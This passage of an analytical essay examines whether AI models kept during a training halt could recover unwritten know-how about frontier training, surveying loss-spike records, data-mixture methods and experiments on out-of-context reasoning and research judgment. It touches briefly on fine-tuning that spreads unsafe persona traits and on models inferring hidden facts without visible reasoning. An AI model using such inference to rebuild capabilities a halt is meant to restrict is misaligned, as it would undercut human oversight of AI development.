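The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. The team counted a spike wherever z passed 5. A spike with a high z can be harmless. One reached about 15, but the loss rose only from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, and training continued unaffected.

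| Run | Peak learning rate | Training steps | Spikes in the final run | Share of all spikes in first 40% of steps | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 8e-4, then falling | 600,000 | 65 | 91% | 3 |
| 3.7B | 4e-4 | 1,100,000 | 225 | 46% | 1 |
| 7B | 3e-4 | 1,100,000 | 403 | 43% | 43 |
| 32B | 1.5e-4 | 1,100,000 | 100 | 52% | 13 |
| 36B | 4e-4 | 1,100,000 | 30 | 67% | 5 |
| 375B, first phase | 1.4e-4 | 210,000 | 83 | 49% | 29 |
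| 375B, second phase | 1.4e-4 | 240,000 | 71 | 62% | 11 |

Each model's name includes its size in billions of parameters. A rollback here means returning to a checkpoint before the latest one. The shares include spikes during training that the team later discarded.

These figures contradict advice that the same team published earlier. *K2-V2* reported that the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40 percent of training, and advised others to expect instability early and tune for it. In several of the newer runs, the share of spikes in that stretch is close to 40 percent, as it would be if they were spread evenly. The team suspects that the learning rate explains the difference. It fell throughout training for K2-V2 and the 0.9B model, but stayed at its peak in the other new runs. A language model that had read only the older report would have told an engineer 40 percent of the way through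 one of these runs to expect few more spikes, but it might have expected them to continue if it had understood why spikes fade as the learning rate falls.

The 7B model needed 43 rollbacks, while the 32B model, which saw exactly the same data in the same order, needed 13. The data therefore do not explain the difference. Neither does a high learning rate, because the 3.7B model had a higher one and needed a single rollback. Readers can rule out both explanations using the released logs, but the team does not offer a better one in its account of stability.

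### Faults that the loss does not show

Engineers at the Chinese company StepFun found that watching the loss is not enough. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes their mixture-of-experts model, in which a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The engineers built a separate server to collect nearly six million messages from 4,096 chips at every training step, which helped them identify three faults.

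Occasionally the loss jumped and never recovered, but resuming from a nearby checkpoint often avoided the jump. This randomness suggested a numerical fault, and simulations pointed to rounding errors in one calculation inside the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates. The engineers moved that calculation to a 16-bit format with finer precision, and the jumps did not return.

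Some experts also "died". Their outputs shrank to almost nothing while the router kept sending them a normal share of tokens, so monitoring the router alone would not have revealed the problem.

In the last layers of StepFun's model, one or two experts produced ever larger outputs while the rest stayed normal. The loss curve looked the same with and without this fault. The engineers found the fault by comparing the largest expert output in each layer with the median. Scaling down the experts' weights only delayed the growth, but capping the activations inside each expert stopped it. With these fixes, the model trained on 17.2 trillion tokens with a single loss spike.

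Moonshot, another Chinese company, did better still with its Kimi K2 (unrelated to the Abu Dhabi models). Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* that Moonshot introduced an optimizer called MuonClip and reported training on 15.5 trillion tokens without any spike. MuonClip monitors the scores that determine how much attention the model gives to each earlier token. When the scores grow too large, it scales down the weights that produce them.

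The spike counts are not strictly comparable, since StepFun counted the spikes that stood out on a plot while the K2 team flagged every z above 5. Even so, MuonClip shows how engineers can put know-how into code without describing it well. Engineers who use MuonClip need less skill at judging that kind of spike because the code contains the remedy, and a retained model would need only a copy of that code.

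Huang and colleagues looked for warning signs that appear before the loss changes. They trained a model with eight billion parameters and deliberately degraded the arithmetic in its attention mechanism. They tracked only the recent changes in the attention weights, which are much smaller than the weights themselves. In one run, the pattern of changes became abnormal about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise, while the loss and gradient size were both still falling. By comparison, the K2 team got ten steps of warning from the gradient. A second monitor measured how evenly the router weighted the experts. Each monitor reacted mainly to faults in its own component, so together they also help locate a problem.

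However, the researchers designed that monitor around a fault they had planted in the attention mechanism, whereas an engineer on a real run does not know in advance which fault to look for. She also needs to know what is normal for her model. On the router measure, released models that work well range from about 49 to 94 percent of the maximum, so no single published value can serve as an alarm threshold.

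### A cause that standard remedies miss

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* explains a failure that its researchers call a time bomb. The run looks healthy for most of its length, then the loss climbs and does not come back down. The problem starts in the output layer, which gives every possible next token a score. Only the differences between scores affect the model's probabilities, so adding the same number to every score should change nothing. A common optimizer, AdamW, slowly pushes all the scores in one direction, which would be harmless in exact arithmetic.

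Computers round numbers, though. If two tokens score 0.25 and 0.75, the second is about 1.65 times as likely as the first. Adding 256 to both scores gives 256.25 and 256.75. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format that most training runs use, the representable numbers just above 256 are two apart, so both scores round to 256. The model then assigns the tokens equal probability, and training on such errors eventually ruins it.

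The researchers tested this by changing the precision of the output layer alone. Lower precision made the failure happen sooner, and 32-bit arithmetic prevented it for as long as they trained. Using a different optimizer for that layer also prevented the failure, because that optimizer does not make the scores grow. They found that older remedies, such as a penalty on large scores called z-loss, reduce the same rounding error. Engineers had used z-loss since Google's PaLM in 2022 without a full explanation of why the growth in scores does damage. Marin, a project that develops models in the open, removed one ingredient of its recipe at a time and found that training became substantially worse without z-loss.

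These results all come from models of at most 1.4 billion parameters, which the researchers trained at high learning rates to provoke failures. The mechanism is convincing, but the work does not show how many spikes in large runs have this cause.

### One spike, worked through

The K2 team describes one incident on its 375-billion-parameter model in enough detail to compare an engineer's options with the public advice. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18.

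Waiting is the easiest option to reject. Half the spikes in that phase of the run lasted four steps or fewer, too short to trigger the automatic test, which requires ten high steps in a row. But this spike raised the loss to about 15 times the test's upper threshold, and the team's standard response to a spike was to resume from the latest checkpoint. A reader of the two K2 reports could confidently say that the run should go back to a checkpoint.

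Deciding how far to roll back is harder. The software returned to step 199,500, the latest checkpoint, and the loss spiked again at nearly the same place. Of ten attempts, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within a few steps. StepFun's rounding fault came and went at random, so a well-read engineer could infer that a spike that keeps returning at the same step probably has another cause. She could also justify a deeper rollback, since the K2 team made 40 of them on this model. But she would find no published reason to choose step 196,000, as the team did, instead of 198,000 or 190,000. OPT's two signals would help only a little, because runs in bfloat16 seldom need the scaling factor. Going back to step 196,000 also meant repeating about 119 billion tokens of training, more than twice as many as in Hugging Face's entire standard proxy run.

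The deeper rollback got the run past the unstable stretch, but more spikes soon followed. Near step 200,520, the software resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got the run past that point.

The PaLM team's remedy is to skip the data, and the evidence for it is mixed. In the small models of *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, skipping the batches that set off fast spikes only postponed the next ones. The K2 team does not mention skipping any data here. If the run did see the same text again after the deeper rollback, the text alone cannot have caused the spike, so the model's state must have contributed. An engineer could defend trying a rollback before skipping data on these grounds.

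Lowering the learning rate has better support. It worked for OPT, and it fits the K2 team's suspicion that a constant high rate kept causing spikes. How much it slows the rest of the run depends on how far the rate drops and how long it stays low. OPT's engineers published the rates they used but no rule for choosing them.

Changing the architecture or the optimizer makes sense only if the engineer knows the mechanism behind the instability. If one expert's outputs are exploding, she can apply the cap described in StepFun's report. If the output scores have been drifting for weeks, she can move the layer that produces them to 32-bit arithmetic. From what the team reports, the K2 spike resembles neither case, because it came suddenly and a rollback fixed it. A design change would have been a guess, and such guesses can fail, as when the OPT team changed its optimizer and then abandoned the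 change.

So a careful reader could rule out waiting, try the latest checkpoint, and then go further back before changing anything else. The public advice doesn't cover how far back to go, and the K2 team's software doesn't choose this either. The team deliberately lets it keep resuming from the same checkpoint, because engineers treat repeated failures as a sign that they need to step in and decide.

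### Methods and recipes for data mixtures

Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, survey the published methods for choosing a data mixture. They write a mixture k as a list of shares that add up to one, and the best mixture as

k* = the k that minimizes L(θ(k))

where θ(k) stands for the model that results from training on mixture k, and L for its loss on text held back from training. Solving this directly would take a full training run for every candidate, so practical methods take shortcuts.

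The methods for setting a data mixture that take the least compute are simple rules. One widely used rule raises each source's natural share to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the shares stay the same, and a higher T favors small sources. If one language makes up 10 percent of the text and another 90 percent, T = 1.43 gives the smaller one 18 percent and T = 3.33 gives it 34 percent. Published multilingual models have used both values. The formula is public, but the engineer still has to choose T, and in this example that choice nearly doubles the smaller language's share. Chen and colleagues note that it is hard to find one value that suits every combination of sources.

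Methods that use more compute train small proxy models on different mixtures. Some then use the best mixture for the large model, which assumes that mixtures rank in the same order at both sizes. Another method, MEDU, asks existing language models to assess how useful each source is, which replaces most of the compute-intensive trials. MEDU matters for a halt because a retained model could make the same assessments.

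The survey covers methods that others can reuse, so it leaves out manual trial and error. But Hugging Face's engineers arrived at 10 percent code by trial and error, and most engineers presumably learn what to expect from a mixture the same way. Someone who learned the field from its methods papers would miss much of that experience. The Hugging Face playbook is valuable partly because it also reports that 25 percent code did not work.

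Some teams publish the mixture itself. The table in *K2-V2* gives shares to six decimal places, such as 7.102195 percent for one collection of code. *K2-V2* explains its choices much less precisely. The more copies of a web page the team had found online, the more often it repeated that page in training, up to ten times for pages with over a thousand copies. The team describes these numbers as "selected heuristically and informed by preliminary small-scale experiments", but does not report the results of those experiments.

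*K2-Horizon* discloses much more about how the team chose its data mixture. The team compared three mixtures: one favored web text, one mathematics, and one the question-and-answer style of text that developers use to teach models to follow instructions. For each, it trained 33 small models and used them to predict benchmark scores at full size. In the largest trials, with 1.5 billion parameters, the instruction-style mixture averaged 40.5 and the web mixture 36.6. But the team predicted that the web mixture would lead by 57.4 to 55.1 in a model of 31 billion parameters, so it chose that mixture. It did not train the other two at full size, so the public record cannot show whether the choice was right. The team also concluded that new and varied data had helped more than any change to the mixture's proportions.

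A training recipe can be misleading without its history. The largest model, for example, switched to a different mixture partway through training because, according to a footnote, the run had started before all the data was ready. The team then chose the second mixture so that the total would match what its other models had seen. A reader couldn't work this out from the shares alone, and might infer instead that the team had planned a curriculum, with some kinds of text first and others later.

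StepFun's engineers write openly about instabilities but disclose less about their data mixture. Their section on the mixture names the sources, and their schedule gives the number of tokens in each stage, but neither gives the shares of web text, code and mathematics in the pretraining data.

### What remains unwritten

Leading companies disclose less. The K2 team complains in *K2-V2* that as frontier models grew more powerful, their data compositions and training dynamics increasingly became "black boxes". The team has an interest in saying so, since openness sets its models apart, but the pattern is easy to find. DeepSeek, which does let others download its models, put the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at $5.6 million. Huang and colleagues point out that this figure excludes the earlier research and trials, where a team would have learned what not to do.

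Even the open teams publish much more about the runs that became models than about those that did not. In the first phase of its largest run, the K2 team counted 184 spikes in stretches of training that it later discarded and 83 in the stretches it kept, so the final loss curve leaves out more than two thirds of them. The team's list of released logs covers 58 runs, all from the six finished models, and omits the roughly 100 small runs used to choose the data mixture.

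Public reports omit the reasons for decisions more often than they omit events. Of the 40 rollbacks on the largest model, 35 followed a spike, but the team does not say what prompted the other five. A reader of the logs could only guess what someone saw in the run that made them decide to roll back.

The public record also becomes sparser as runs get larger. By the usual estimate, the largest K2-Horizon run took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. During a halt, a retained model could therefore study detailed logs of a larger run than anyone would be allowed to repeat. Frontier runs are much larger still, and the companies that do them don't publish such logs.

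The open teams may also be a poor guide to frontier practice because they borrow so much from one another. The K2 team took the dimensions of three models from Alibaba's Qwen series, started from DeepSeek's batch size, and had earlier set K2-V2's learning rate partly by looking at Meta's Llama 3. Borrowing is sensible for a team that can't risk many failures, but it means the public logs mostly record problems with well-known designs. A company with an unpublished design may run into faults that none of these reports describe.

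## Experiments on recovering knowledge that documents leave out

An outsider who guesses at the unpublished reasons for a training decision usually cannot check the guess. Experimenters avoid this problem by starting from an answer they know, giving a model texts that omit it, and testing whether the model can supply it.

### A city known only by its distances

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, asked whether censoring a dangerous fact from training data would keep a model from learning it. They used fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small, specialized set of texts. In one task, each text gave the distance or compass direction between a known city and a place labeled, for example, "City 50337". One distance puts the place on a circle, and a few more leave only one possible location, in this case Paris. None of the texts identified the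 place as Paris. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away and added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorized.

They then asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to name the city, without showing the model the distances again or letting it reason in writing. It answered correctly 56 percent of the time.

Another task required the model to combine many weak clues. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time from one that does so 80 percent of the time, with 90 percent confidence, takes at least 122 flips. Models trained on one flip at a time did not state the bias very accurately, but those trained on the 80 percent coin leaned toward the higher figure clearly enough for the researchers to classify 22 of 24 models correctly. Models could also write out the definition of an unnamed function, even one as arbitrary as x + 883,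 after seeing only its inputs and outputs. They did poorly, though better than chance, when the examples came from two functions and were not labeled by function. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were tested on.

These results bear on the strongest claim about engineering judgment, that a model already has it. The model made the inference during training, before anyone asked it a question, so a model trained on thousands of reports might likewise have absorbed a pattern that none of them states. But each unnamed city had about 5,000 texts devoted to it, and no literature on loss spikes is that dense. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that realistic training data would bury the clues among irrelevant documents, though they add that the variety of such data might also help. The model also knew a great deal about Paris beforehand and only had to recognize it, whereas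 an engineer deciding how far to roll back a run has no list of familiar answers to choose from.

### How far the effect has grown

In later experiments, models inferred broader things than the name of a city. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, a short guide to this research, describes a model that learned to make risky financial choices from examples that never mentioned risk, and then described itself as risk-loving. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues trained a model to give 19th-century names for birds, and that the model began to act as if it lived in the 19th century.

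This spread from a narrow lesson to general behavior is now partly predictable. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often fine-tuned models show a trait on the subject they were trained on and on other subjects. After a standard transformation of both rates, the relationship between them is close to linear. The researchers used lines fitted to some models to predict the behavior of a model they had left out. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, the median score was 0.94 for a flattering persona and 0.67 for an unsafe one.

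Models have also become better at combining facts without writing down the intermediate steps. Evans gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and requiring an immediate answer. The model has to find the year and then the winner (Camilo José Cela). In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt reported that recent models can chain two and even three facts this way.

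Models' ability to infer what documents leave out has clearly grown since 2024, but mostly for general traits and conclusions that follow from chains of well-known facts. A model might learn from many logs that cautious teams roll back early. It would have more trouble inferring a particular number, such as the loss at which one team's software restarts a run, because few documents contain evidence about it.

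A retained model would often have to infer from documents it is given, such as a company's private logs, instead of from its own training data. In 2024 this worked much worse than inferring from training data. Treutlein and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the same examples in its prompt and found that it essentially failed to identify the cities, although they did not let it reason step by step. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested models that reason at length on finding and then using a hidden structure in a sequence of tokens. The frontier models did not solve the tasks completely, though many did markedly better than models with downloadable weights. They did best when the hidden structure was a simple line.

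### Rebuilding code from papers

A more practical test is to give an agent a research paper and ask for working code. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, treat this as a problem of tacit knowledge and define the term formally. Reproducing a paper requires many decisions, such as how to scale the data or when to lower the learning rate. They ask which of these decisions a given agent can get right with four growing sets of resources:

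R₀ = the paper itself

R₁ = R₀ + the papers it cites and their code

R₂ = R₁ + execution feedback from attempts to reproduce it

R₃ = R₂ + many similar papers, their code, and feedback from running that code

Execution feedback means the errors, logs and scores that come back when code runs. A paper's tacit knowledge is then

K = {decisions that R₀ does not settle but R₃ does}

Li and colleagues sort the knowledge that documents leave out, K, into Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge according to which resource first settles a decision. The knowledge is relational if cited code settles the decision, somatic if feedback from running the code does, and collective if practice across the community does.

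The definition is precise enough to test, but it has odd consequences. Since it depends on the agent, a paper contains less tacit knowledge when a better agent reads it. A decision that even R₃ leaves open does not count as tacit knowledge. A secret a company has never disclosed also falls outside K, so success at recovering K is not evidence that an agent could recover such secrets.

The PaperRepro system builds code in stages. Five language-model reviewers rank the cited papers by how useful their code would be, and the system keeps the best few. It sorts the target paper's components into those it can reuse, those it must adapt, and those it must write from scratch, then assembles a first version. An agent repeatedly runs the code, compares the result with the paper's, and edits the code. Finally, it consults lessons that the system compiled by reproducing groups of similar papers. The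 system kept a lesson only if it recurred in at least half of a group and improved results on separate papers.

The researchers used 191 papers to compile these lessons, 30 to select them and 40 to test the system. The test papers cover recommendation systems, time series and learning on graphs. The score, called the performance gap, is the difference between the official code's results and the agent's, as a percentage of the larger result. PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04 percent, against about 35 percent for the best earlier system running on the same language model, Claude Opus 4.5. PaperRepro's gap ranged from about 3 percent for long-term forecasting to 25 percent for detecting anomalies.

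Li and colleagues also removed one component at a time, in two of the three fields:

| What the system lacked | Kind of knowledge it was meant to recover | Gap, recommendation | Gap, time series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Analysis of cited code | Relational | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Lessons from similar papers | Collective | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Execution feedback | Somatic | 49.6% | 52.3% |

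Losing execution feedback hurt results the most, but this may largely reflect ordinary bugs that any programmer would find by running the code. It may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems that experience matters more than reading. Code that doesn't run scores zero, which counts as a gap of 100 percent. If half the programs crashed and the rest matched the official results exactly, the average gap would be 50 percent, about what the researchers measured. They do not report how many crashed.

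The word "somatic" overstates the result. Collins used it for skills like riding a bicycle, whereas here it covers whatever debugging can find, including mismatched array dimensions and numerical errors. Such problems matter in model training, as StepFun's rounding fault showed, but finding them is a different skill from judging a loss curve at a glance.

The agent's instructions for each repair also include the paper's reported results, and the loop stops once the agent's result is close enough. A team training a model more capable than any before it has no such target, so it can't tell from the final score alone whether it made a poor choice or reached the limit of the method. A team restarting after a halt could aim for the known scores of retained models until it caught up with them. But a team rebuilding a frontier model would see the final score only after weeks of training, while PaperRepro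 could make many attempts, each of which took at most two hours.

There are smaller reasons for caution too. Li and colleagues chose test papers from 2025 onward so that the language model would not have seen them, but at least three had circulated as preprints in 2024. None of the 40 papers concerns frontier pretraining. The system also did much worse without its filter for cited papers, with gaps of 44 and 48 percent, even though extra resources never hurt under the formal definition. An agent with a company's whole archive might therefore need a lot of help deciding what to read.

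The lessons are the most encouraging result for recovery because they turned tacit practice, which had existed only across scattered code, into written advice. Early lessons were simple engineering rules, such as keeping data on the same chip as the model, and later ones covered training tricks and method design. Lessons compiled by one language model also helped other models, including larger ones.

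### What tutors do and what they say they do

Experts often leave records of what they did without explaining why. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can supply the explanation. The experts were math teachers responding to children's mistakes. Earlier researchers had interviewed four such teachers and turned their answers into a three-step guide, which served as the experts' own account of their skill.

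Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 short conversations, each ending with a child's mistake and two replies to it, one from a novice tutor and one from an expert. They asked the model to extract the experts' thinking as a series of steps. For comparison, they had it write such steps from its general knowledge alone.

They then recruited people with no experience of tutoring math and gave each group different guidance or none. Between 85 and 99 people in each group replied to new mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers averaged the two scores. Without guidance, novices scored 0.84 points below experts. The experts' own account reduced the gap to 0.43, and the steps that GPT-4o wrote without conversations reduced it to 0.48. Novices given the steps drawn from the conversations scored 0.09 points above experts, a difference that could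 easily be chance.

The comparison separates the model's general knowledge from what it learned from the record of the experts' behavior. Its general knowledge was about as good as what the experts could put into words. The additional gain came from the record, as Polanyi would have expected.

However, the model recovered fairly little. Its gain over the experts' account was almost all in how caring the replies were, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. The model's second step told tutors to acknowledge the student's effort, and about 60 percent of that group's replies opened with a phrase like "Good try". The experts' guide listed encouragement as one option among ten. The experts may have thought it too obvious to stress, or the guide's format may have hidden it. Encouragement is also easier to spot in a transcript than the reason for choosing one hint over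 another.

To check that the model had not just copied the experts' style, Cho and colleagues varied the number of conversations it saw. With one to three, its guidance led to replies near or below the experts' level, and with more, the quality rose and then leveled off. They take this as evidence that the model learned decision patterns, but a model that only copied style would also improve with more examples. In a more convincing test, they replaced the model's steps with general tutoring tips from two universities and colleges. The tips matched the steps on overall quality but scored 0.4 to 0.6 points lower on usefulness. So the model had learned something specific to teaching math, even if the experts had expressed most of it themselves.

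The result held when Cho and colleagues wrote and scored the replies again with two Claude models from late 2025. An older, weaker Claude model extracted nothing helpful. Eight people with tutoring experience agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's scores, though less on usefulness than on caring.

An AI company could run the same experiment on its training logs. In place of conversations, it would use records of a run's state when something went wrong and what the engineer on duty did next. The K2 team's newer runs contain 105 rollbacks in total, about a third of the number of cases given to GPT-4o. The rollbacks also lack an equivalent of the novice's reply, which showed the model what an expert would avoid.

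### Learning taste from journals

Research taste is judgment about which problems and experiments are worth the effort and what their results mean. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used the decisions of academic journals to try to teach models to judge what is worth the effort. They reduced each published article to a short pitch containing only its research question and underlying theory, then had the models predict which of four tiers of journal had published it. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

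In management research, Gong and colleagues fine-tuned models on 4,479 pitches labeled with their tiers, then tested them on 120 newer ones. The best, a small four-billion-parameter model, was right 59.2 percent of the time. A panel of 48 journal editors and board members, deciding by majority vote, was right on 41.6 percent of the pitches where the vote was not tied. Eleven frontier models without this training averaged 31.1 percent, even with instructions based on experts' criteria. Across eight social sciences, the best fine-tuned models scored between 55.0 and 85.5 percent.

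Each editor saw only eight pitches, and the editors barely agreed with one another about tiers, which helps explain their poor showing. Gong and colleagues argue that the skill belongs to the institution, which combines thousands of unreliable judgments into a fairly consistent ranking. They identify this skill with Collins's collective tacit knowledge, supposedly the hardest kind for machines.

The frontier models' training data probably included a great deal about which journals are prestigious, yet the models could not apply it when sorting pitches into tiers. That counts against the idea that training on the public record is enough to give a model a field's judgment. But the models failed partly because they used the rating scale poorly. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87 percent of the pitches in a single tier, and six of the eleven models never used the lowest. When Gong and colleagues asked which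 of two pitches had appeared in the better journal, GPT-5.2 got 78.7 percent right without fine-tuning, compared with 84.3 percent for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1. The models that weren't fine-tuned could rank ideas fairly well, and much of what they lacked was knowledge of the journals' cutoffs, which fine-tuning on a few thousand examples supplied.

Training on examples also worked better than training a model to reason. When Gong and colleagues rewarded a model for reaching the right tier through written reasoning, it scored only 40.3 percent. But some of what the fine-tuned models learned was superficial. When the researchers cut the pitches down to brief statements of the idea, a small model's score fell from 57.5 to 33.3 percent, while a larger model's fell only from 55.0 to 49.2 percent.

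A journal's tier also doesn't measure whether an idea is right. The models learned what editors accept, including any prejudice against unusual work. Engineers have a firmer check on their taste, because they can measure whether a change lowered the loss in a proxy run.

### Where the traces of frontier training are

In these experiments, models recovered the judgment where it had left many traces, or where they could run something and see the result. The traces were thousands of distances, the code of cited papers, experts' replies to children, and journals' decisions. Someone had also collected them and matched each with the situation it came from. Little such material is public for frontier training, and it comes mainly from what Gong and colleagues call the top tier, because teams seldom publish the ideas they rejected.

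AI companies have far more records. Their logs, code changes and messages presumably show what the engineers saw, what they tried next and which proposals they turned down. A company could fine-tune a model on these records much as Gong and colleagues did, by pairing each proposed change with the team's decision. This would take very little computing. Gong and colleagues' four-billion-parameter model needed about an hour on one A100 chip, which can perform at most about 10¹⁸ operations in that time. The cap on further training in MIRI's draft treaty is 100,000 times higher. A larger model and longer logs would take more computing, but probably still well under the cap, though the draft's limits on research might forbid such work. A halt would keep models from learning this part of the know-how only if the archives disappeared or nobody gave a model access to them.

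Even a complete archive records only the choices the engineers made. A model trained on the K2 logs might learn to copy the rollback of about 3,500 steps that got the largest run past a persistent spike. The logs don't show whether a rollback of 1,500 steps would have been enough, and the only way to find out is to rerun the training with the shorter rollback.

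## Tests of models' judgment before any trial is run

The strongest claim about retained models is that they already have an engineer's judgment and can use it without running a trial. Researchers can test this by asking a model to make a decision whose result they know but hide from the model. They have done so with competing research ideas, decisions from agents' past work, proposals for safety research, and training runs where the model sees only the beginning.

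### Recall and judgment

A correct answer in such a test may come from memory. Suppose a tester asks whether a small model does better with 10 or 25 percent code in its training data. A language model trained on Hugging Face's playbook can answer 10 percent without understanding data mixtures. The answer is useful, but it doesn't show how the model would handle a decision that nobody has written up.

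Testers can guard against recall by using results that appeared after the model's training data ends, unpublished results, or experiments they run themselves. Recent results work only until newer models are trained on them. A test built from late-2024 papers is fair for a model whose training data ends in June 2024, but a 2026 model's training data may include all of those papers. A high score for the newer model would be hard to interpret, though a low score would still be evidence against its judgment.

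Even a new experiment's result may be predictable from well-known advice. Recognizing that the advice applies takes some judgment, but not unwritten knowledge.

### Which idea will work better

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models short descriptions of two competing methods and asked which would perform better. Each of the 1,585 test pairs came from a conference paper that had compared both methods on at least three benchmarks, and the method that won on more of them counted as better. To keep models from recalling the results, each pair included at least one method published after June 1, 2024, when the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ends, and the models could search only for older papers.

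GPT-4.1 answered 51.9 percent of the questions correctly, and reasoning models such as o3 did about the same or slightly better. Wen and colleagues call this no better than guessing, which may be a little harsh. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the ideas, and counted the answer as wrong if the model changed its choice. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25 percent under this rule, while one that always followed the same irrelevant preference would score 50 percent.

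Fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs raised GPT-4.1's score to 77 percent, but GPT-3.5's only to 53.7 percent. As with journal decisions, the public record contained a usable pattern that GPT-4.1 applied only after fine-tuning.

Human experts did worse than the fine-tuned model. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, and gave them 45 pairs. The majority vote was right on 48.9 percent of the pairs, compared with 64.4 percent for the model, a difference of seven pairs. Even the best researcher on each topic, picked after the fact, averaged 60 percent. However, these researchers were judging strangers' methods from a summary, whereas an engineer on a training team knows the system being changed and the results of earlier changes.

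The strictest test of whether the model was relying on recall used ideas that had never been public. Researchers in an earlier study had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. The fine-tuned model predicted how 33 of these ideas would perform against their baselines and was right about 21, or 63.6 percent. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so the result is only weak evidence that the skill extends to unpublished work.

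*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) built on this approach using results from public leaderboards, and found that small fine-tuned models did as well as or better than frontier models.

Frontier models have since shown some of this judgment without fine-tuning. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had language models propose 288 changes to programs for eight old Kaggle contests, which are public data science competitions. They ran every change and asked five models to predict the new scores. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether the score would rise or fall for 82 percent of the changes. The actual outcomes explained about half the variation in its predictions (R² = 0.49). GPT-6 Astra got the direction right 76 percent of the time.

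All five models underestimated large effects. When a change moved the score by two standard deviations, the best model typically predicted about 1.2. Some of its errors were plain misjudgments. Opus 5.5, for example, predicted that a stronger penalty on large weights would hurt a dog-breed classifier by 1.29 standard deviations, but it helped by 1.00.

No model's training data could have included these results, because Bansal and colleagues had only just produced them. But the contests are old, so the training data may well include how past competitors fared with similar changes. The runs also lasted at most 15 minutes each, and none trained a large language model. *TasteVal* (2026), which mainly measures how well models choose experiments to run, includes a similar prediction test.

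Predicting a result is a different skill from knowing which experiment is worth running. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six models research papers first made public in August and September 2026, too recent for much follow-up work to exist. The models proposed 415 small experiments, and Kanke had nearly all of them run. The models forecast whether each result would pass a set threshold more accurately than a simple base rate did. They did less well at choosing experiments. Each model or team of models ranked its own five proposals. In 38 percent of cases, its first choice was the proposal that a panel of language models valued most, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. But taking the proposal that the model had written first did about as well. Language models made all these value judgments, so Kanke could not determine how human researchers would have ranked the proposals.

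### Decisions in the middle of a task

Engineers more often have to decide what to do next partway through a job than choose between two finished ideas. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built Taste-Bench from decisions of this kind, which they collected from the records of 2,677 agent runs on programming tasks and 1,132 on AI research tasks. The research runs came from a public release by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

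The decision points came from two kinds of cases. In the first, two agents attempting the same task reached comparable points and then took different directions, and only one succeeded. In the second, a single agent took one direction, ran into a failure, and finished the task by taking another. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, located these points and described the two options in neutral words. The model under test saw the task, the record up to the decision, and the two options, but nothing that happened later.

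One question came from an agent's attempt to repair a language model whose loss had risen from about 2.55 to 10.5 after someone altered its table of word embeddings. The agent had found that the numbers in the table were unusually small. It could either retrain the table while leaving the rest of the model unchanged, or try a finer series of rescalings. Retraining lowered the loss to 7.38, while the best rescaling lowered it only to 10.15.

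Pan and colleagues then used four other language models to filter the questions. They dropped a question if all four models could answer it from the wording of the options alone, or if the four didn't all agree on the better option after reading the full record. Of 4,657 candidates, 502 remained, 390 from programming and 112 from AI research. Two human reviewers were shown the outcomes for a sample. Of the 172 judgments in which a reviewer preferred one option, 170 matched the benchmark's answer. This supports the benchmark's answers, but it doesn't show how well people would have chosen before seeing the outcomes.

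Each model answered every question twice, with the options in both orders, and got credit only if it was right both times. Random guessing therefore scores 25 percent on average, and a model that always picks the first option scores zero. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of the 14 models, averaging 59.7 percent with programming and research weighted equally, and 62.5 percent on the research questions alone.

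| When the deciding evidence appears | Questions | Average of 14 models | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in the record before the decision | 158 | 62.3% | 79.7% |
| Inferable from hints in that record | 219 | 42.9% | 57.5% |
| In the first result after the decision | 56 | 31.5% | 44.6% |
| Only after further work | 69 | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The models did worse the later the deciding evidence appeared, and on the group of questions where it appeared latest, they did no better than guessing. The decision about how far to roll back the K2 team's largest run would belong in that group. But the low score there follows partly from how Pan and colleagues sorted the questions. They had a language model estimate how far ahead an observer would need to see before the right choice became clear. Veterans might see it sooner, but there are no human scores to test this. Some of the outcomes may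 also reflect luck, since each option was usually tried in only one run.

The overall score also doesn't measure how often a model gets everyday decisions right, because the questions from single runs are all cases where an agent went wrong at first, and the filter removed the easiest choices. GPT-5.6 Sol may have had an advantage because it wrote the questions.

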